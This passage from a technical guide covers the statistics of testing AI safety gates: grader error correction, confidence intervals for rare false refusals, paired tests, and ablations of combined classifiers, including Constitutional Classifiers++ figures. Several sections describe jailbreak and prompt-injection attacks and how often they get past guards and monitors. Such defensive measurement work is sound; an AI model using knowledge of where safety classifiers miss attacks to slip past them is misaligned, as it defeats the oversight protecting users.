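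The paper also reports two figures for DCR's compliance on OR-Bench, 83% in the main results and 93% in two tables that vary the training settings, apparently for the same model. SCANS scored 87%, so which method ranks higher depends on which figure is correct. Both model graders gave DCR 80%, which suggests that 83% is correct. The paper has no human labels for these outputs, so it can't show which grader is most accurate.

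### Grading harmful answers

Recognising a harmful answer is harder than recognising a refusal, especially when an attack has distorted the output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic graders with 6,642 human labels on the results of attacks against four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders were right 53% or 57% of the time on average (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the graders didn't make them reliable, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

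These errors can change which attack looks most effective. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gives a grader many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

This near-chance result may not hold for all outputs, because people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals. Suppose a test produces 900 plain refusals, all graded correctly, and 100 harder responses, of which the grader gets 57 right. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%, but it is little better than chance on the responses that determine the attack success rate.

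This may partly explain why other checks have been more favourable. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model graders agreed with people on 80 examples at least as well as people agreed with one another. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 81% to 84% agreement between a model grader and people on whether answers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi were safe.

A grader's agreement with human labels also depends on the standard the labellers used. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could label a response harmful even if its instructions would never work. A grader that looks for useful answers would disagree with those labels even if it applied its own standard perfectly.

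Model graders' scores also depend on how their instructions are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. It graded 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful under one version and 37.5% under another. The models at the two ends of the ranking rarely changed places, but those in the middle often did. GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% of answers graded harmful, against 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

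Changing the grading model can have just as large an effect. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that switching between two recent graders changed the measured attack success rate by about 30% for each of two models. Testers should therefore report the exact grading model and instructions, and use the same ones for every gate they compare.

Some answers require expertise that a general grader lacks. Quan and colleagues used specialised software to find protein sequences that were likely toxic, and the best language model grader recognised only 17.5% of them. A general grader is clearly a weak check on this kind of output, although the software's predictions are not laboratory results.

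### Correcting for the grader's errors

Even a fairly accurate grader can greatly overstate a low false refusal rate. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 1% of 10,000 benign prompts, and the grader catches 95% of refusals but mislabels 3% of normal answers as refusals. It counts 95 of the 100 real refusals plus 297 of the 9,900 normal answers, so the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the recorded refusals are grading errors. If a new gate halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 3.5%.

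On harmful prompts, the same grader would also make the gate look worse, by understating how often it refuses. If the true refusal rate were 90%, the grader would report 85.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates rates below a certain level, which is 37.5% for this grader, and understates rates above it.

The standard correction comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Let r be the true refusal rate, m the measured rate, s the share of refusals the grader catches, and f the share of normal answers it misreads. The measured rate is made up of correctly graded refusals and misread answers:

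m = sr + f(1 − r)

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here, (0.0392 − 0.03) ÷ (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.01, which recovers the true rate of 1%. Testers estimate s and f by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a sample of outputs.

The correction fails if s equals f, because the grader's verdict then contains no information about refusals. If s is only slightly larger than f, small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the result. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a true rate of −0.5% for a measured rate of 2.5% in this example. Researchers sometimes replace a negative estimate with zero, but the negative value may mean that s or f is wrong.

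When refusals are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on f. If f were 2% instead of 3%, the measured 3.9% would imply a true rate of about 2.1%. If f were 4%, the estimate would be slightly negative. Checking 1,000 normal answers by hand and finding 30 misread would leave f uncertain over roughly the range from 2% to 4%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the correction lowers a measured HIV rate from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 points, mostly because only 32 uninfected people were available to estimate the test's false positive rate.

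It is often simpler for people to read every output the grader marked as a refusal. In the example above, they would read 392 outputs and reject 297 as wrongly marked, leaving a refusal rate of 0.95%. They should also read a sample of the other outputs to estimate how many refusals the grader missed.

Comparing two systems is riskier, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts made it look 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. The same could happen with two gates if one refuses in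 stock phrases and the other in indirect language, so testers should estimate s and f separately for each gate.

### When people disagree about the label

Experts disagree about how to label some prompts. If someone asks how a piece of malware avoids detection, one security expert may think that defenders need the answer, while another may think it would mainly help attackers. Sometimes they disagree because the policy is vague, and the operator can resolve the disagreement by clarifying the policy.

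Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two people who labelled responses for Quan and colleagues agreed on 90.5% of them. Refusals and answers were about equally common, so this gave a kappa of 0.81. If both raters had labelled 90% of the responses as answers, they would have agreed on 82% by chance, and the same 90.5% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.47. Testers should publish both the percentage agreement and kappa, along with how often the raters used each label.

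Disputes cluster in certain subjects. In Zhang's experiment, changing the wording of the instructions moved the share of harmful answers by up to 39.6 percentage points on copyright requests, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test set, so they could account for about 10 points of the 12-point change in the six models' average. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly finds that model graders are better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

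Leaving out disputed prompts can reverse a comparison. Suppose raters agree that 900 prompts are benign and are split on another 100, which the test suite also labels benign:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed prompts refused | 9 of 900 (1%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Disputed prompts refused | 61 of 100 (61%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| All prompts refused | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

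Gate B looks better on the full suite, but Gate A makes fewer clear mistakes. Testers should report all three rows, because publishing only the first would hide how the gate handles ordinary questions from biologists and security researchers, which are the most likely to be disputed.

Another option is to give disputed prompts their own label. The guard model in *Safety Context Injection* (2026) can label a prompt safe, unsafe or controversial. A tester who needs a yes-or-no result still has to decide whether to count controversial prompts as safe or unsafe, and should report that choice.

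### Verdicts that a program can't read

Many guard models write their verdicts as text, which a program must then extract. *DARWIN* (2026) lists the extraction rules for six guard models. For ShieldGemma, the program compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so it always gets a verdict. For the other five, it looks for a label or code in the text and may not find a usable one. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes cases in which Llama Guard 2 produced conflicting labels.

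How testers count unreadable verdicts can determine which gate looks better. Suppose Gate A always gives a readable verdict, detects 85% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 3%. Gate B is tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. It flags 780 of the harmful prompts, passes 70 and gives unreadable verdicts on 150. It flags 20 of the benign prompts, passes 880 and gives unreadable verdicts on 100.

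| Unreadable verdicts for Gate B | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 91.8% | 2.2% |
| Counted as let through | 78% | 2% |
| Counted as blocked | 93% | 12% |

If the tester leaves out the unreadable verdicts, Gate B beats Gate A on both measures. But a deployed system still has to allow or block the requests that produced them. If it allows them, Gate B misses more attacks than Gate A, and if it blocks them, Gate B refuses four times as many benign prompts. Testers should count an unreadable verdict according to what the deployed system would do, including any retries, and report how often verdicts are unreadable.

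Unreadable verdicts can be common enough to affect results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) leaves Qwen3-32B out of one ranking because 21% of its verdicts were unreadable. With that many unreadable, a model that was right on 80% of its readable verdicts would have given a correct, readable verdict on only 63% of all items.

An unreadable verdict from a grader is different, because it doesn't affect what the user receives. The tester can run the grader again and, if that fails, ask a person. If that would take too long, the tester can calculate the result twice, once counting all the unreadable cases as harmful and once counting them all as harmless. If the ranking stays the same, it is safe from this problem. Leaving the cases out is risky because they may not be typical, for example if the grader refuses to grade the worst answers. Zhang left out the 4.6% of verdicts that were unreadable,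 but reports that the main conclusions held when they were handled in other ways.

The same choice arises when an answer makes no sense. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o graded 311 of a model's answers in Swahili and marked 129 unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. The attack success rate is 41% if the invalid answers count as failed attacks and 59% if they are left out. In English, where no answers were invalid, the rate is 3% either way.

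## How many test prompts does a claim need?

Even with perfect labels and a perfect grader, a test covers only a sample of the prompts people might send, and another sample would give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this sampling error as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The most familiar method is unreliable when the rate is close to zero, and developers now report false refusal rates that low.

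### Why the usual formula fails near zero

The usual 95% interval for a rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of interval for tests of language models. The interval assumes that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If a gate refuses none of 250 safe prompts, p and the margin of error are both zero, so the formula gives a range from 0% to 0%. That range wrongly implies that 250 prompts are enough to prove the gate never refuses a safe request.

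Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that such intervals are usually too narrow on small test sets. In their simulated tests of 100 questions, with true scores spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula does far worse when the true score is near zero. A gate that falsely refuses 1% of harmless prompts has a 37% chance of refusing none in a test of 100, and the interval then misses the true rate.

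The warning from Bowyer and colleagues covers tests with fewer than a few hundred items. But when the refusal rate is low, the number of refusals matters more than the number of prompts. A test with 6,000 prompts and no refusals still gets a zero-width interval.

The Wilson interval avoids this by using the spread that each possible true rate would produce, instead of the spread at the measured rate. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

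[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is calculated from the probability of each possible count of refusals. Its upper limit is the true refusal rate at which a tester would have a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of refusals or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate at which a tester would have a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

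| Refusals | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 250 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.51% | 0% to 1.46% |
| 2 of 1,000 | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.8% to 6.5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

The three methods nearly agree on 50 refusals, but with two the usual formula allows a negative rate.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, while Wilson can fall short for rates very close to zero, as *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* points out. Wilson falls short there because its lower limit is too high, which makes a gate look worse than it is. Either interval therefore works for a claim that a rate is low.

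*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives newer guidance for tests with fewer than 100 items, and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, because they were too narrow in nearly all of the paper's simulations. They fail completely when a test has no refusals, since every resample also contains none.

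### The rule of three

If a gate's true false refusal rate is p, the chance that it refuses none of n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The approximation is known as the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the full formula for early medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If a gate refuses none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true false-refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. This limit is lower than the 1.46% in the table because the whole 5% chance of error is now on the upper side, which suits a claim that a rate is "no more than" some figure.

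To support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 benign prompts with no refusals. Each refusal raises the requirement:

| Refusals seen | Prompts needed to support a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 6,000 |
| 1 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | about 12,600 |
| 5 | about 21,000 |

A gate can easily fail this test even if its true rate is below 0.05%. At a true rate of 0.04%, it has only a 9% chance of getting through 6,000 prompts without a refusal, and at 0.01% the chance is 55%. A tester who expects a rate of about 0.01% would do better to plan for 12,600 prompts and allow up to two refusals, which gives an 87% chance of passing. The tester has to fix the number of prompts in advance. Someone who starts with 6,000 prompts and adds more after each refusal gets several chances to pass, so the 5% limit on errors no longer holds.

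### Telling two low rates apart

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refused 0.050% of live traffic and their earlier exchange classifier refused 0.038%. To plan a test that could tell two such rates apart, using separate prompts for each gate, the tester needs this many prompts per gate:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For refusal rates of 0.050% and 0.038%, the formula gives roughly 480,000 prompts per gate, of which the gates would refuse about 240 and 182. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses a simpler approximation, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the gap, which gives about 489,000.

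| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per gate |
|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 0.05% and 0.025% | 94,000 |
| 0.05% and 0.038% | 480,000 |

If both refusal rates fall to a tenth, the test needs ten times as many prompts, because it depends on the number of refusals and these become ten times rarer. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example of detecting a gap of three percentage points. That is far too few for gates that refuse less than 0.1% of benign prompts. An operator can get hundreds of thousands of requests from live traffic, but these are usually unlabelled, so they give a flag rate, not a false positive rate.

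### When both gates see the same prompts

Testers can often manage with fewer prompts by giving both gates the same ones. A prompt that both gates refuse, or both allow, says nothing about which gate refuses more. Only the prompts on which they disagree carry information about the difference. Suppose an old and a new gate see the same 1,000 benign prompts:

| | New gate refuses | New gate allows | Total |
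|---|---|---|---|
| Old gate refuses | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Old gate allows | 6 | 964 | 970 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

The false refusal rate falls from 3% to 1.8%. A test that did not account for the pairing would give a p-value of 0.08, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the gates were equally likely to refuse. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

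McNemar's test uses only the 24 disagreements. If the gates were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, so the split should be close to 12 and 12. With b and c as the two counts of disagreements:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (18 − 6) ÷ √24 = 2.45

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.014, so the same data now give fairly strong evidence that the new gate refuses less.

The formula is an approximation, so for small counts a tester can calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. The chance that 24 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6, in either direction, is 0.023. This exact test is conservative because counts change only in whole steps. A variant called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.015 here.

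The choice between the exact and mid-p tests matters most when the gates disagree on very few prompts. If the old gate refuses five prompts that the new one allows, and the reverse never happens, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.063 and mid-p gives 0.031. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the methods in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The mid-p test never exceeded its intended 5% rate of false findings. The exact test's rate never reached 4%, so it missed real differences unnecessarily. Arawjo also recommends mid-p for small tests.

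The same net change can come from very different numbers of disagreements. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38-point rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations, a net change of about 19. If the classifiers had blocked 19 conversations and changed nothing else, the rise would be highly significant under McNemar's test. If 119 conversations had gone from answered to refused and 100 from refused to answered, because the model's answers vary between runs, the p-value would be 0.20. Testers should therefore publish the number of conversations that changed in each direction.

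Pairing saves the most prompts when the two gates' refusals largely overlap, and almost none when their refusals are unrelated. If Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused everything the exchange classifier did and a little more, about 65,000 shared prompts would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 480,000 for each gate.

### Prompts from the same template

All these calculations assume that prompts are independent. In many suites they are not, because the writers turn one template into dozens of prompts by changing a name or an object. A gate that wrongly refuses one version will probably refuse the others too.

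Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate school maths problems affects the variation in a model's score. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score between samples was typically 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

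The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of a score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between templates. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths problems, so ten variants per template give a design effect of about 7.7. By this formula, 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. ρ could be quite different for safety prompts, so testers should estimate it from earlier results.

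One remedy is to resample by template. The tester draws whole templates at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the prompts from each, and recalculates the rate. The tester does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For two gates tested on the same prompts, the tester resamples the difference between their rates in the same way. In Qiu's experiment, this raised coverage from 69% to 93% with 20 templates, but only to 85% with ten, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. Qiu got better coverage by estimating ρ from other problems and widening the ordinary interval to match.

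Resampling can't help if there are no refusals. A cautious tester can instead apply the rule of three to the number of templates. If a gate refuses none of 6,000 prompts made from 60 templates, and all variants of a template always get the same verdict, the result supports an upper limit of about 5% on the refusal rate, not 0.05%.

Similar prompts don't need this treatment if the suite always contains the same mixture of topics, because the mixture then adds no variation between samples. When Qiu kept the mixture fixed in another set of maths problems, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time.

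### Running the same prompts again

Language model output is partly random, so a system may answer a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next. Repeating each prompt reduces this noise but doesn't add new prompts. A tester who runs 250 prompts 24 times each gets 6,000 results, but can't use them to claim a false refusal rate below 0.05% on benign requests in general.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined tests that ran 99 coding problems five times each. Treating the 495 runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone. The tester therefore has to decide which claim to make. For a claim about new prompts, the tester should average the runs for each prompt before calculating the interval, or resample prompts first and then runs within each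 prompt.

Miller calculates that, for yes-or-no questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, running each question four times halves the variance of the score, and even unlimited runs can remove only two-thirds of it. A tester estimating a rare false refusal rate with 6,000 runs should therefore usually use 6,000 different prompts. Miller also advises against making the model less random just for the test, since this can change the average score and means the tester is no longer measuring the system people use.

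### Comparing many topics

A tester who compares two gates on many topics will probably find a difference somewhere by chance. If the gates don't really differ and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false finding across 16 independent tests, one per topic, is 56%. Repeating them in seven languages makes 112 tests and raises the chance to more than 99%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 16 topics, a result then needs a p-value below 0.0031. Under McNemar's mid-p test, that takes at least nine disagreements on a topic, all in the same direction, instead of five. Arawjo considers this correction too strict when comparisons share test items, and recommends less strict methods, such as Shaffer's procedure or, with at least 30 items, the Romano-Wolf procedure. Testers can also limit the problem by naming a few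 important topics in advance and treating unexpected results on other topics as leads to check with new prompts.

A suite divided among topics also supports a weaker claim about each topic than about the whole suite. Suppose 6,000 prompts cover 16 topics equally and the gate refuses none. The 95% upper limit on the refusal rate is 0.05% overall, but 0.8% for each topic, which has only 375 prompts. For 95% confidence that all 16 topic limits hold at once, each has to rise to about 1.5%.

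### Does the difference matter?

With enough prompts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. By sending 100 million requests to each gate, a tester could reliably distinguish a refusal rate of 0.050% from one of 0.049%, but few operators would replace a gate to get one fewer refusal per 100,000 requests.

In a small test, "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. If one gate catches 45 of 50 attacks and another catches 40 of a separate 50, the p-value is about 0.16, but a ten-point gap could matter a lot. Before testing, the tester should decide how large a difference would change the decision, and afterwards check whether the confidence interval rules out a difference that large. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval for small paired tests with yes-or-no results.

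### What more prompts cannot fix

An interval accounts only for sampling error, not a grader's mistakes, so Arawjo recommends using human labels to correct the interval as well as the score.

An interval also doesn't help if the test prompts don't resemble real use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their older pair of classifiers and their exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, the older pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. Testing on a million more WildChat prompts would have made the 0.1% estimate more precise, but it would not have revealed the different rates on live traffic.

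Attackers cause a deeper problem because they choose their prompts. If a gate stops all 300 attacks in a test suite, the rule of three gives a limit of about 1% on its miss rate. That limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source, so it doesn't cover adaptive attacks. The *Best Practice Document* from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both adversarial testing and refusal testing from its scope, so testers of safety gates can't rely on it for a standard number of prompts.

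## Does a new component improve on the old one?

When a developer adds a classifier to a gate that already has one, comparing the old and new gates shows whether the whole gate improved. To find out how much the new classifier contributed and whether the old one is still worth running, the developer also needs an ablation, a test that removes or swaps one component and keeps everything else fixed.

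### Four versions of the gate

To compare a new component with the legacy component (the one already in use), the tester runs four versions of the gate: with neither component, with only the legacy one, with only the new one, and with both. Every version protects the same model and receives the same prompts, and the same grader judges the results. The tester sets the thresholds so that every version with a classifier wrongly flags the same share of benign prompts.

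Here are invented results for 1,000 attacks, with a false positive rate of 1%. The protected model refuses some attacks by itself, so the first row isn't zero.

| Version | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Neither component | 10% |
| Legacy only | 80% |
| New only | 85% |
| Both | 88% |

Added to the bare model, the legacy component gains 70 percentage points and the new one gains 75. Removed from the pair, the legacy component costs 3 points and the new one costs 8. A developer could truthfully advertise the new component as adding 75 points or 8. Which figure matters depends on the decision:

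| Decision | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Put the new component on an unprotected model | New only, against neither | 75 points |
| Add the new component to the legacy one | Both, against legacy only | 8 points |
| Replace the legacy component with the new one | New only, against legacy only | 5 points |
| Keep the legacy component beside the new one | Both, against new only | 3 points |

Each component adds much less when the other is already running, because the two mostly stop the same attacks. Suppose that 740 attacks fail whichever component is running, 60 fail only against the legacy one, 110 fail only against the new one, and 90 succeed against both. Of the 900 attacks that the model doesn't refuse by itself, the legacy component lets 200 through and the new one 150. If their misses were independent, about 33 attacks would get past both (200 ÷ 900 × 150), but 90 do, nearly three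 times as many.

Statisticians call the gap between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects an interaction. The pair gains 78 points over the bare model, while the separate gains add up to 145, so the interaction is −67 points. Most of that was unavoidable, because adding both gains to the bare model's rate would give 155% of attacks stopped, and the maximum is 100%. The comparison with independent misses is therefore a better guide to how much two strong components overlap.

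### Why the false positive rates must match

If the gate blocked every prompt that either component flagged at its old threshold, it would stop 910 of the 1,000 attacks. It would also flag more benign prompts, perhaps 1.8% instead of 1%. Some of its 11-point lead over the legacy component would then come from flagging more prompts of every kind, and loosening the legacy threshold would have the same effect. In this example, tightening both thresholds until the pair again flags 1% of benign prompts lowers its detection rate to 88%.

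Many combinations of two thresholds give the same false positive rate, so the tester should choose a combination using separate data. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation prompts that differed in kind from the test prompts. For example, the ordinary benign validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while those in the test were all about coding.

*AutoDojo* (2026) shows that an unmatched comparison can mislead. It tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding a guard called PIGuard cut the success rate to 0.0%, but the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated for the benchmark still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the guard in place.

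### A published four-way test

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) reports all four versions for a pair of safeguards that protect an AI assistant when it deals with outside agents, such as a travel company's, on a user's behalf. One safeguard, language conversion, turns each incoming message into fixed fields such as price and date, so that persuasive text never reaches the assistant. The other, data abstraction, makes personal details vaguer before the assistant sees them. For example, a home address might become "departing from the Paris area".

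Privacy attacks try to extract personal information, and security attacks try to manipulate the assistant's choices or actions. These are the success rates against GPT-5 on travel planning:

| Version | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Language conversion only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Language conversion and data abstraction complement each other well on privacy attacks. If their failures were independent, 6.9% of attacks would succeed against both safeguards together, close to the 7.8% measured. On security attacks, language conversion provides nearly all the protection. The success rate is higher with both safeguards than with language conversion alone, but the difference is between about three successes and one in roughly 92 attacks, so it could easily be chance. A tester who used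 only security attacks might have dropped data abstraction and left users' private details much more exposed.

These safeguards have no threshold to match, so Abdelnabi and colleagues checked whether the assistant still did its job. In the privacy tests, adding both safeguards raised the average rating of its plans from 8.07 to 8.42, while the share of the task it covered fell slightly from 96.6% to 95.6%. The safeguards therefore didn't reduce attacks by making the assistant useless.

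### How the combination rule moves both errors

The simplest rules block a request if either component flags it, or only if both do. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the effect of each rule for medical tests whose errors are independent. With D₁ and D₂ as the two detection rates and F₁ and F₂ as the false positive rates:

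- If either flag is enough, detection is D₁ + D₂ − D₁D₂ and the false positive rate is F₁ + F₂ − F₁F₂.
- If both must flag, detection is D₁D₂ and the false positive rate is F₁F₂.

Requiring only one flag catches more attacks and blocks more benign requests. Requiring both does the reverse. Real components often make the same mistakes, so these formulas can be far out. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe a correction based on the correlation between two tests. For a correlation ρ among attacks, the chance that both components flag an attack rises by:

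ρ × √[D₁(1 − D₁) × D₂(1 − D₂)]

The chance that at least one flags it falls by the same amount. The same correction applies to benign prompts, with F in place of D. The next table shows the results for two classifiers that detect 80% and 85% of attacks and each flag 1% of benign prompts. In the last column, the stronger classifier catches every attack the weaker one catches, and both flag the same benign prompts.

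| Rule | Rate | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | Detection | 97.0% | 89.9% | 85% |
| | False positives | 1.99% | 1.50% | 1% |
| Both flag | Detection | 68.0% | 75.1% | 80% |
| | False positives | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1% |

Overlapping errors remove most of each rule's benefit. With an error correlation of 0.5, the either-flags rule catches 5 percentage points more attacks than the better classifier alone, compared with 12 if errors were independent. The both-flag rule produces about 50 times as many false positives as it would with independent errors.

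Fanshawe and colleagues give a real example, in which patients took the same bowel cancer test twice. The test found nine of ten cancers the first time. If the errors had been independent, the two tests together should have found 99% of cancers, but the patient whose cancer it missed tested negative again, so the second test found no additional cancers. Ten patients are too few for a precise estimate, but a classifier run twice is likely to miss the same attacks both times. The overlap in errors also meant fewer false alarms, since 86% of the healthy patients tested negative both times, compared with the 81% expected from independent errors.

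An ablation can also show that a combination adds nothing. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor that reads a model's internal features with a hand-written rule for parsing sentences, and required both to flag. The pair caught every case with no false positives. Because both had to flag, the rule must also have caught every case by itself. The rule had no false positives either, so the pair was no better than the rule alone, although the paper describes the pair as strictly better than either monitor.

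**A weighted average** combines the two scores before applying a threshold. For example, if each classifier alone flags scores above 2, an equally weighted average might use a threshold of 1.5. An attack that scores 1.7 and 1.6 would get past both classifiers, but its average of 1.65 would be flagged. A benign request that scores 2.3 and −1.5 would trigger one classifier, but its average is only 0.4. Averaging uses information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. It helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes, because a false alarm from one is then less likely to coincide with a high score from the other.

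**A cascade** in which the second stage makes the final decision has the same error rates as a gate that requires both stages to flag an input, but it runs the second stage much less often. However good the second stage is, it cannot catch an attack that the first stage misses.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the example of a two-stage cascade in which 5% of inputs are harmful. The first stage detects 90% of them with a false positive rate of 30%, and the second detects 85% with a false positive rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the cascade raises precision from the first stage's 14% to 57% but lowers detection from 90% to 76.5%. If the first stage flagged everything the second did, precision would be only 31%, the same as for the second stage alone. *Agentic Security* describes two prompts to the same underlying model as "one detector with extra latency" because they tend to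 fail on the same inputs.

Kramár and colleagues found that sending more prompts from the probe to the language model in their two-threshold cascade reduced the error at first, but made the results worse beyond a certain point. This would happen if the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong. However, they found this point by trying a range of thresholds on the test data, and the error bars overlap for most settings.

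### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues give the fullest public account of a company replacing the parts of a working gate. They compare four systems meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest is their own version of the 2025 pair of classifiers. The table shows compute relative to this oldest system and discovery rates per thousand queries.

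| System | Protected model | Compute | Serious attacks found | Discovery rate | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

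To reduce the compute used by the exchange classifier, the researchers put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. This first stage checked all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the second stage. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold saving, so only part of the reduction came from the cascade design.

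The final system replaces the small first-stage classifier with a probe, which selects the exchanges that go on to the second-stage classifier. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two stages' scores (55% probe and 45% classifier).

The fall in compute is the clearest result. The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage cascade and a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. These differences are far too large to come from small changes in the test.

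### What the probe contributed

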